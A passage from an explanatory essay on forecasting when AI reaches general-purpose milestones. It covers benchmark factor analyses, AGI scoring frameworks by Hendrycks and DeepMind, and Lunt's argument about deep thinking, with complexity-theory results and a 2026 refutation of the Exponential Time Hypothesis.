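The evidence is clearest for a broader division between knowledge and reasoning. A model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Logical and quantitative reasoning improved with training in long chains of thought, even in small models that scored poorly on knowledge. Developers can therefore improve reasoning without increasing knowledge, so the two are separable in practice. The study had very few good questions at level 5 or above, and its strongest model was OpenAI's o1, which newer systems have long since overtaken. Its results therefore can't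 show whether abilities separate further at the level of difficult research.

### Tests that measure something else

Any of these analyses can go wrong if a test does not measure what its name suggests. Zhou and colleagues set two conditions for a good benchmark. Its questions should demand a substantial and varied amount of the ability in its label, and little of anything else. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both. Some of the mismatches were large:

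| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Other demands that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Finding details in a text |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about when events happened | Everyday knowledge |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Finding details and picking out relevant information |

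OmniMath did at least test logic and abstraction too. The criteria are strict, since a benchmark would fail for lack of variety if all its questions required the same high level of logic. But however strict the criteria are, a test that also requires abilities it isn't meant to measure is a problem for factor analysis. Two tests of supposedly different abilities may correlate because both require everyday knowledge.

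A different problem, contamination, occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model can succeed by remembering them. Kearns cites studies in which trivial changes, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Contamination can distort a factor analysis in either direction. A developer's models will seem good at everything if their training data contains many leaked benchmarks, while a single leaked benchmark can look like a special talent.

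Hardy and colleagues found that the identity of a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variation in scores on the public ranking, more than the model's architecture did. They caution that this effect combines many factors, including training practices and poor documentation. Still, it shows that the models in these studies are not independent of one another, since many are adaptations of the same few originals.

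Keeping test questions secret would reduce contamination but would not fill the gaps in what benchmarks cover. Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) finds large gaps in tests of attention, learning, social understanding and metacognition, which is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. It also notes that many of the good existing benchmarks are fully public.

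### Uneven profiles

Language models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others. The ADeLe Team argues that these two claims are inconsistent, but factor analysis compares models with one another, while jaggedness usually means unevenness by human standards. If every model were much better at recalling science than at solving visual puzzles, and newer models were better at both, a single dimension could still rank them all correctly.

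Comparisons with people do show large differences. By the summer of 2026, the best models scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 81% for experts in the relevant field. Capable people without that training got 22%, slightly worse than guessing. On visual puzzles such as the ARC-AGI tests, most people solve nearly all of them, while many models have done badly. By August 2026, the best models had probably passed the average person on such puzzles, but not the best human solvers.

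Ordinary people beat many models on the puzzles but lose to them on the science questions, which resembles a double dissociation. Something in the two tests must therefore be separable, but it need not be a kind of thinking. The puzzles also require a model to handle images or grids, and the science questions reward a breadth of memory that no person has.

### Measuring unequal progress

There is thus reasonably good evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate abilities, but not for most finer divisions. The abilities that matter most in timeline arguments, such as having new ideas or learning on the job, are largely missing from these studies, so we can conclude little from the absence of those abilities from the list of factors.

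Showing that two abilities improve at different rates is harder still. In Krakauer's data, scores rose by 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 9 points a year on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Top scores on MMLU were already approaching an estimated ceiling of 94%, which left little room for improvement, so the difference does not mean that mathematical ability was growing almost four times as fast.

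Demand scales avoid the ceiling as long as someone keeps writing harder questions. However, going from level 3 to level 4 in natural science may not be as big a step as it is in logic. Researchers could use calendar time as a common unit by recording when the best models matched an average adult on each ability and when they matched an expert. If going from average to expert took two years for knowledge and five for visual puzzles, progress would be unequal in a way that matters for a milestone defined by human performance. This comparison would require secret questions, good human scores, and repeated tests of successive models under the same conditions.

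Even then, a forecaster would need to know why one ability was slower. If developers had invested little in it, as in Epoch AI's contingent explanation, it could catch up quickly once they invested more. A delay that persisted despite years of heavy investment would be a much stronger reason to expect the milestone to come late.

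## Can a list of abilities be turned into a date?

If advanced AI requires a known set of abilities, a forecaster can check which are missing and estimate how long each will take. Two groups have drawn up such lists from research on human thinking. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives each AI system a score out of 100. Google DeepMind's framework, by Burnell and colleagues, compares systems with a sample of people and gives no overall score.

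### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence and make each worth 10 points, so an AI that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
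| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what you discussed with someone yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
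| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is split into narrower parts that are scored separately. In long-term memory storage, 4 points go to linking pieces of information, such as a face and a name, 3 to remembering stories and events, and 3 to exact recall. Neither model earned any of these 10 points. GPT-5's next lowest score was for speed, because it was slow with images, sound and a mouse pointer, though quick with text and arithmetic.

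Hendrycks and colleagues base these numbers on descriptions of tasks rather than a fixed exam. A grader decides whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. The definition should therefore outlast any one benchmark, but two graders may disagree. Later scores would help forecasters, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

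The zero for memory depends on a disputed rule that workarounds don't count. A model can seem to remember a project if the whole project fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once, or if it can search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

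In *a bad definition of agi*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, a critic asks why chain of thought is not a contortion too, since it uses a model's strength in writing to make up for weakness in logic. Yet GPT-5 probably used it for some of its answers. The objection is good if the forecast is about what AI will be able to do, because a notebook that works is as useful as a memory. Researchers can test whether notebooks work over several weeks by letting models use them.

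### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (including planning and holding back an impulse). Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

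Burnell and colleagues care about what a system achieves, whatever its mechanism, and would test the whole product with its built-in tools. A chatbot that keeps good notes could therefore do well on their memory tests and still get 0 for memory storage under the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. The groups also disagree about speed. Burnell and colleagues would measure it but do not count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware. Storage and speed together make up a fifth of the points in the 2025 definition.

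The DeepMind protocol has three stages:

1. Researchers test the system on many tasks for each faculty. They keep the questions private, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party audit the results.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
3. For each faculty, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

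Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties, so a system that did would be more capable than it may sound. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only 1 person in 11 would be above the median on all ten.

Even so, this standard may be too low for forecasts about jobs. *Do we already have AGI?* describes an earlier DeepMind scheme that compared AI with skilled people, because employers hire specialists instead of people picked at random. In that scheme, a system is "competent AGI" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled people and "expert AGI" if it matches the 90th. A model could outperform the median adult on every faculty years before it matched the median accountant at accounting.

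### The tests so far

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks covered worst, including executive functions. DeepMind ran it with Kaggle, a website for data science contests.

A set of games called Turn Bench won the prize for executive functions. In one game, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. One of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building it. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of the two designers, reports that all five human testers found the harder games trivial. The designer also doubts that scores on such games carry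 over to real work.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry, in which models schedule employees' shifts and software computes the best possible answer for comparison. The average score across models was 81.5 out of 100 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top scorer, fell from 100 to 53.8. How well a model plans evidently depends on the size of the problem, so a single score for planning would be hard to interpret without knowing that size.

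Both tests measure skills that older benchmarks neglected, but neither can place a model at a human percentile. One compares models with a computed optimum, and the other used five testers, far too few to represent the adult population.

DeepMind followed these in November with Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 easy questions in families of four variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Their average fell to 85.6% when they had to solve all four variants correctly across repeated attempts. Errors in perceiving images, such as miscounting objects, caused 73% of the wrong answers.

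Neither taxonomy has a separate entry for this sort of consistency. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, named the lack of it as a weakness of current systems. The News' *New AGI benchmark* reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive abilities and expects it in five to ten years. A forecaster could check off every item on a list and still miss a requirement the list omits.

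### From gaps to years

The most explicit forecast from either list comes from Adam Khoja, a co-author of the 2025 definition. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased confidence in this forecast.

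The essay sorts advances by size. "Business-as-usual" work is incremental engineering. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and a "paradigm shift" is on the scale of pretrained transformers. Khoja and Hiscott then go through the areas where GPT-5 lost points:

| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Advance they expect it to need |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%; people average 88.9% | Business as usual |
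| Intuitive physics | The best models did slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible | Business as usual |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text | Business as usual |
| Spatial memory | GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below people | Business as usual |
| Hearing and voice | A startup's voice models outperformed those of the largest AI companies | Business as usual, with more effort |
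| Invented facts | GPT-5 gave false answers to over 30% of questions on one test; Claude models did so much less often | Business as usual |
| Continual learning | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | A standard breakthrough |

Some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. Spatial reasoning scores rose 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), leaving 18 points to reach the human average. At the same pace, that would take another ten months. Intuitive physics showed no such trend, and the essay relies on the expectation that general progress will help there too. The startup's success suggests that large companies were neglecting audio, which is a good reason to think the gap could close quickly.

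The essay's weak point is how it converts the size of an advance into a number of years. It does not base its dates on how often standard breakthroughs occur, or how long they take once companies start looking for one. Khoja's probabilities are therefore a judgment informed by the list, and someone could accept every row of the table and still give a much later date.

Readers can still check what the forecast implies. A model that scores above 95 has lost fewer than 5 points, so it must have earned more than 5 of the 10 points for memory storage. The chance that a model does this by the end of 2028 must be at least 50%, and higher if the other gaps might stay open. The essay discusses six other abilities on which models lose many points. Suppose each has a 90% chance of improving enough by then, independently of the rest. The chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so the memory breakthrough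 would need a 94% chance to give 50% overall.

That is implausibly high for what Khoja and Hiscott call the most uncertain gap. The forecast makes more sense if the abilities tend to improve together. The large general factor in benchmark scores gives this some support, although those benchmarks largely leave out memory over weeks.

The consultancy Forrester has already used a much shorter list to claim that AGI is here. In August 2025 it defined AGI by self-learning, collaboration and tool-building, and expected the first of four stages between 2026 and 2030. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached that stage in September 2026. Astra had written its own software libraries while playing the unfamiliar games in a test called ARC-AGI-3. It scored 62.7% with the organizers' setup and 99.9% with an OpenAI setup that improved its memory.

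What Astra learned disappeared at the end of the run. Forrester considers such temporary learning just enough to count as self-learning, but the 2025 definition requires memory that persists. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote that definition, disputes that AGI has arrived. According to Forrester, he now argues from a different list of ten requirements, drawn up for a bet. The prediction came true partly because the requirements for its first stage were so low.

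### Adding up unequal abilities

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the score rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that pace it would pass 95 in about September 2028, close to Khoja's median, and reach 100 in early 2029. Extending each ability separately gives a very different picture:

| Ability | Points gained in 29 months | Points left | Months left at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | 12 |
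| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | 19 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 1 | 29 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | 44 |
| Working memory | 2 | 6 | 87 |
| Storage, retrieval and speed | 0 | 23 | Never |

Extending the total in a straight line gives too early a date, as in the earlier example with two abilities. But "never" is no more credible than 2029, because an ability can stay at zero for years and then jump when someone invents a method for it, as reasoning jumped from 0 to 7 between these two models. Two models are also too few to show that progress on any ability is linear.

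A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at 0% would average 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, with memory storage as the missing ability, and say the system would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the average with a family of means. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean is

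Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to low scores. At 0 the formula has to be replaced by its limit, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls further it approaches the lowest score. With nine abilities at 100%, the results depend on the tenth as follows:

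| Tenth ability | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Fourati's measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. It gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, whereas their ordinary averages are 27% and 58% (a point more than the original total). Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a mean of ten abilities are not measured in the same units.

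The measure is also very sensitive to how it treats zeros. Fourati replaces them with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Keeping the zeros would give 0%, and replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell whether a score should be zero, a tiny positive number or 1%.

A straight line through Fourati's two scores reaches 100% in 2036, seven years later than a line through the averages. But all these means reach 100% on the same day, when the last ability does, so the rule for combining scores doesn't affect when an AI will meet the full definition. It affects only how far an AI seems from meeting it and when an AI will pass a lower threshold, such as 95%.

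Weights matter for lower thresholds too. If memory storage were worth 4 points instead of 10, a system with no lasting memory could score 96. Weighting the ten abilities equally also produces odd weights for the narrower skills within them. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as keeping a musical beat, while the quality of the AI's voice is worth 3. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favor breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

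Forecasters can avoid choosing weights by naming a milestone, listing only the abilities it requires, and estimating when AI will be good enough at all of them. For example, an AI could automate research without being able to tell musical notes apart, but it would need to plan, perhaps at the scale where the scheduling scores collapsed.

### Human abilities and other targets

The LessWrong critic's larger complaint is that the 2025 definition assumes an AGI will be built like a person. The critic borrows an example from the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which each alien person is made up of several wolf-like animals that exchange thoughts by sound. Each animal alone is about as intelligent as a wolf. An AI with a similar design could be as capable as a human and still fail the test if the graders disabled the links between its parts.

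Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some aspects of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems may have processes that people lack. A list of human abilities is still a reasonable place to look for gaps in AI, because people are the only known minds that can do all human work. It is less suitable as a set of conditions for predicting when AI will reach a milestone, since an AI might get there without some of the abilities that people use.

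Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a prediction of automation. They distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", which could do all AI research by itself, and from "Replacement AI", which would do almost every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They write that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on which milestone they are asked about. Sarma and colleagues report that the median dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164. Asking about the same milestone in a different way can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

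Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time economic deployment takes. But Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers judge the same technology differently when they picture whole occupations instead of tasks. Even a well-founded date for a score of 95 would not resolve that discrepancy.

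## Is there a deep kind of thinking that language models lack?

Some forecasters expect advanced AI to come late because of a single missing ability. Taylor Lunt, a programmer who blogs about AI, made one of the most explicit arguments of this kind in the 2025 post *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lunt argued that language models would plateau because they are good at shallow thinking and terrible at deep thinking.

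### Two definitions of deep thinking

In that post, shallow thinking means recalling information or processing it in simple ways, such as blurting out a reply in conversation or doing arithmetic, however complicated. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as when someone thinks of a clever joke or a brilliant idea. People cannot do it by consciously following steps.

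In a follow-up post, Lunt leaves out the unconscious mind and defines deep thinking as the demanding kind that produces new "critical insights", and shallow thinking as the use of insights one already has. For example, working out for the first time that a chess piece can threaten two others at once would be deep thinking, while looking for such a fork in the next game would be shallow.

The two definitions classify some cases differently. If a mathematician works through pages of algebra and consciously arrives at something nobody knew, that is shallow thinking by the first definition and deep thinking by the second. The second is more useful for forecasting, since it is unclear what would count as a machine's unconscious mind. But it has no sharp boundary, because insights range from small to large. Lunt also wavers on whether the two kinds of thinking differ fundamentally, leaving the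 question open in a footnote to the first post but calling the distinction "real and fundamental" in a later comment.

### Training AlphaGo Zero and running it

Lunt's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play Go. It started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself in three days. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game, which made the next search better.

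Lunt counts AlphaGo Zero's training as deep thinking because it discovered strategies from scratch. Using the finished network to play a game is shallow because it mostly applies those strategies, and Lunt estimates that a game takes 10 to 100 billion times less computation than the training did. A language model in use resembles the finished player. To think deeply about an unfamiliar problem, an AI would have to run the way AlphaGo Zero trained, which Lunt thinks requires a new architecture and far more computation.

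The size of that gap depends on how the program plays. DeepMind reported 4.9 million training games, with 1,600 steps of lookahead for each move. One more game with the same lookahead would take about a five-millionth of the computation used for the training games. The ratio reaches the billions only if the network picks its moves with no lookahead (4.9 million × 1,600 is about 8 billion). Many settings lie in between, and more lookahead generally means better play, so the example looks more like a range of effort than two separate kinds of thinking.

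It also suggests that deep thinking can be built from shallow steps. In each game, AlphaGo Zero used what its network already encoded, and it made its discoveries by storing the lessons and repeating the process millions of times. Developers do something similar when they train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lunt doubts that language models produce much insight of their own even during training, but calls this a gut feeling. If training can produce such insight, a company could train a model for weeks on one important problem, and the model would not need to think deeply while in use.

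Lunt's point about feedback is stronger. A computer can simulate millions of games of Go in days, but nobody can simulate the human body or the economy nearly as well, so an AI would have to wait for slow experiments. This is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine than in programming. But it doesn't show that language models lack something people have, because people have to wait for experiments too.

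### From a millionfold gap to a date

Lunt guesses that GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from early 2025, had at least a million times too little computing power for deep thinking. The compute forecast in *AI 2027* has the available computation growing 2.25-fold a year, a rate Lunt considers aggressive. After t years it has grown by a factor of 2.25ᵗ, so a millionfold increase takes

t = ln(1,000,000)/ln(2.25) = 13.82/0.811 ≈ 17 years.

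That points to about 2042, and Lunt thinks new algorithms would be needed as well. The arithmetic is right, but the million is a "very rough guess" that Lunt does not derive. The growth rate also leaves out better algorithms, which let the same computation accomplish more. The table shows how long it would take to close gaps of different sizes, first at Lunt's rate and then at 6.75-fold a year, which is the combined rate if better algorithms also tripled the value of each unit of computation every year.

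| Gap in computation | Years at 2.25-fold growth | Years at 6.75-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 17 | 7.2 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 26 | 11 |

Kokotajlo asked in the comments when Lunt expected a superhuman coder. *AI 2027* defines this as an AI that can do the programming involved in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. Lunt guessed 2050, but with so little confidence that the guess was "essentially worthless". Lunt was more confident that it would not happen before 2037. Kokotajlo thought it would probably happen within about five years, and said the rest of the *AI 2027* team expected it within about ten.

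### Width, recurrence and written notes

The first of Lunt's two complaints about the architecture of language models is that they are too wide and not deep enough. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers but is up to 49,152 units wide. Lunt argues that it therefore cannot solve a problem of more than 96 steps before producing the next token. One example is the Collatz procedure, which halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 27, the procedure takes 111 steps to reach 1. GPT-3 has too few layers to count these steps one by one in a single pass, though it could have memorized the total.

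Lunt also thinks so much width encourages a model to memorize patterns instead of forming general concepts. It might learn that correlation is not causation once for psychology and again for software testing, without connecting the two. The idea is plausible, but Lunt offers no measurements to support it, and one commenter argued that models are not nearly wide enough to represent a complicated situation well.

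Another commenter compared GPT-3 with the brain. People can react consciously in about 200 milliseconds, and a neuron takes about one millisecond to influence its neighbors, so a reaction can involve a chain of at most 200 neurons. Lunt replied that nobody thinks deeply in 200 milliseconds, and that signals in the brain can loop back and continue for much longer. That is fair, but by the same reasoning we should judge a language model by what it does over thousands of tokens, not in a single pass.

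The second complaint is about that longer process. A transformer lacks what engineers call recurrence, because its signals move from layer to layer and never loop back. Lunt compares the model to a person who has to stop every ten seconds to write down one word, and who then forgets everything about the problem except the words on the page.

Several commenters, including the statistician Radford Neal, pointed out that this misdescribes attention. When a model processes a new token, layer 40 can use what layer 39 produced for every earlier token. Software normally stores these intermediate results, so the model has more than the words to work from. Lunt then made a narrower claim, that each layer has a wide internal stage and some of what is computed there doesn't reach the layer's output. A tentative judgment that a text is political might be lost and have to be worked out again at the next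 token. The reply was that these stages are only a layer or two deep, so repeating their work takes little computation.

The complaint is still partly right, because stored results can only be used by higher layers. Layer 40 can use the earlier results of layer 39, but not those of layer 41. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a chain of reasoning that stays inside the model can pass through at most 96, however long the text is. To continue the chain, the model has to write a token, which then goes back in at the first layer. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, even though the model stores much more than the text.

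Kokotajlo agreed that the lack of recurrence probably holds AI back significantly, but doubted that it would keep AI from becoming a superhuman coder. He imagined a person whose short-term memory disappears every ten seconds, but whose brain implant writes their thoughts to a file and keeps it in view. The person would find this miserable at first, but after years of training would learn to use the text to think, much as reasoning models do.

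Lunt conceded that such a system could in theory become a superhuman coder. His only objection was that it would waste effort repeating the same computations. Kokotajlo answered that the first superhuman coder might be inefficient, just as the first viable airplanes were very poor compared with today's. By this point they disagreed about efficiency rather than about what is possible.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

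Mathematicians can say more exactly what written notes add. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute in one pass only what a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute. Each gate in these circuits checks whether enough of its inputs are on. A circuit for a longer input can have more gates, but not more layers.

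TC⁰ circuits can add, multiply and sort numbers, because much of that work can happen in parallel. They have trouble when each step depends on the one before. For example, someone lines up five cups and repeatedly swaps two of them:

| Positions swapped | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| First and third | C B A D E |
| Third and fifth | C B E D A |
| First and second | B C E D A |

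Complexity theorists generally assume that no TC⁰ circuits can find the final order for swap lists of every length. If they are right, any given transformer will fail at this task in one pass once the list is long enough. Adding layers only raises the length at which it fails.

The difficulty disappears if the model writes out the order after each swap, as in the table, because it then needs only the latest row and the next swap. In 2024, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, writing them out helps little. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can solve tasks like the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, they can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps the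 computer takes also grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

So Lunt is right that a language model can't do some things in one pass, but that limit doesn't apply to a model that writes out its reasoning. The theorems don't prove the opposite view either. They show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that the number of tokens required would be practical. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a particular model might handle every list of swaps that anyone actually gives it.

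### Hard problems and useful shortcuts

Lunt's argument also assumes that the most valuable problems take exponential time. For an input of size 100, a procedure that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Lunt counts curing cancer, writing bestselling novels and improving AI among the exponential problems. As evidence, Lunt quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that if P equaled NP there would be "no special value in 'creative leaps'". P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

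These classes describe families of problems whose cases vary in size, n. A problem is exponential only if the number of steps needed to solve it grows exponentially with n. Lunt admits to stretching the terms, but the stretch matters because curing cancer is a single problem and has no n.

A family of problems can also be very hard in the worst case but manageable most of the time. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables meets every condition on a list. According to lecture notes from MIT, programs often solve SAT very efficiently in practice, although some practical cases still take them exponential time. Similarly, Lunt says there are at least 10¹²⁰ possible chess games but only about 10⁴⁰ without obvious blunders, and experienced players use patterns to rule out most of those too.

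The more serious problem is that exponential difficulty applies to people as much as to machines. If curing cancer required 10³⁰ steps of thought, no human researcher would ever do it. People solve hard problems by using structure in those problems that allows shortcuts. Knowing whether P equals NP would not help us judge whether people or language models are better at finding those shortcuts.

Lunt's own explanation of genius makes it harder to separate deep thinking from the thinking language models do. Lunt suggests that great researchers do better because they have absorbed more of their field's existing insights and spend longer thinking about the problem. After that, on Lunt's account, discovery is mostly random exploration. Developers can give a model more knowledge and more time to think, so nothing in this account rules out a language model making discoveries, though it does suggest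 why that might be expensive.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the best-known conjectures about how hard such problems are. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each condition involves at most three variables, such as "A or B or not C". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false values. Researchers had found faster methods than trying them all, but these still took exponential time. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this was unavoidable, meaning that for some number c greater than 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case.

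OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a faster algorithm on October 26. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model found its proof on October 16, and the company checked it the next day with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, gives the running time as

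2^(O(n/√log n)).

The O allows for a constant multiplier. Since √log n keeps growing, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis ruled out.

The gain comes extremely slowly. If we leave out the constant and take logarithms to base 2, the exponent falls to a quarter of n at 65,536 variables but does not reach a tenth of n until 2¹⁰⁰ variables. With the constants included, the new methods are much further from being useful. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that one family of these algorithms cannot beat the best earlier method on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with over 1,800 digits.

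In theory, the result applies far beyond 3-SAT. Strassle shows that any problem a machine could solve by guessing an answer and checking it in t steps has an algorithm that takes less than exponential time in t. But this doesn't always help when we measure a problem in its natural units. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that problems such as vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link in a network, now have subexponential algorithms. If the chosen points also have to be connected, however, a natural translation into logic uses about n log n variables. Substituting that for n in the bound gives an exponent of roughly n√log n, which is larger than n, so the saving disappears.

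The new running time grows faster than any polynomial, so whether P equals NP is still open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible. The paper proves that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero, which would rule out 2^(n^0.99), for example. With this hypothesis, researchers can keep their usual way of proving that other problems are hard.

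Lunt's premise needs at most that P and NP differ, so the refutation does not affect it. The refutation is still a warning against relying on widely shared beliefs about what cannot be done. *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* (2016) defends a paper that relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which has now been refuted too. The author's best guess was that the stronger version was true, and most people consulted agreed. Ryan Williams of MIT was among the doubters, and he told AFP after the announcements that he felt vindicated (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

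### Can outsiders recognize deep thinking?

Lunt admits that it is hard to tell from the outside whether a solution took deep thinking, because the problem may have been easy, or the solver may have memorized the answer or known insights from similar problems that made the search much shorter. To rule these out, we would have to inspect the model's workings or know exactly what it had learned beforehand.

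The new algorithm for 3-SAT shows how difficult this is. The problem was not easy, and there was no published algorithm to memorize. But someone who doubts that the model thought deeply can still say it combined insights from the existing literature. That description would also fit a human who had read the same literature and made the discovery. In the AFP interview that The Standard published, Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thought process.

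Forecasters can avoid the question by stating the claim in terms of results. Lunt did this by predicting that at the end of 2027 AI would still not generate important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The refutation already counts heavily against that prediction. If the claim is instead about a hidden strategy, it is no longer a reason to expect a milestone to come late, because an AI that can overturn a central conjecture by shallow thinking may also be able to automate AI research that way.

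The same problem affects Lunt's reply to a commenter who cited the steady growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. Lunt said that such benchmarks measure only shallow thinking. That could be true, but supporting it requires a test of deep thinking.

### Testing with unfamiliar games

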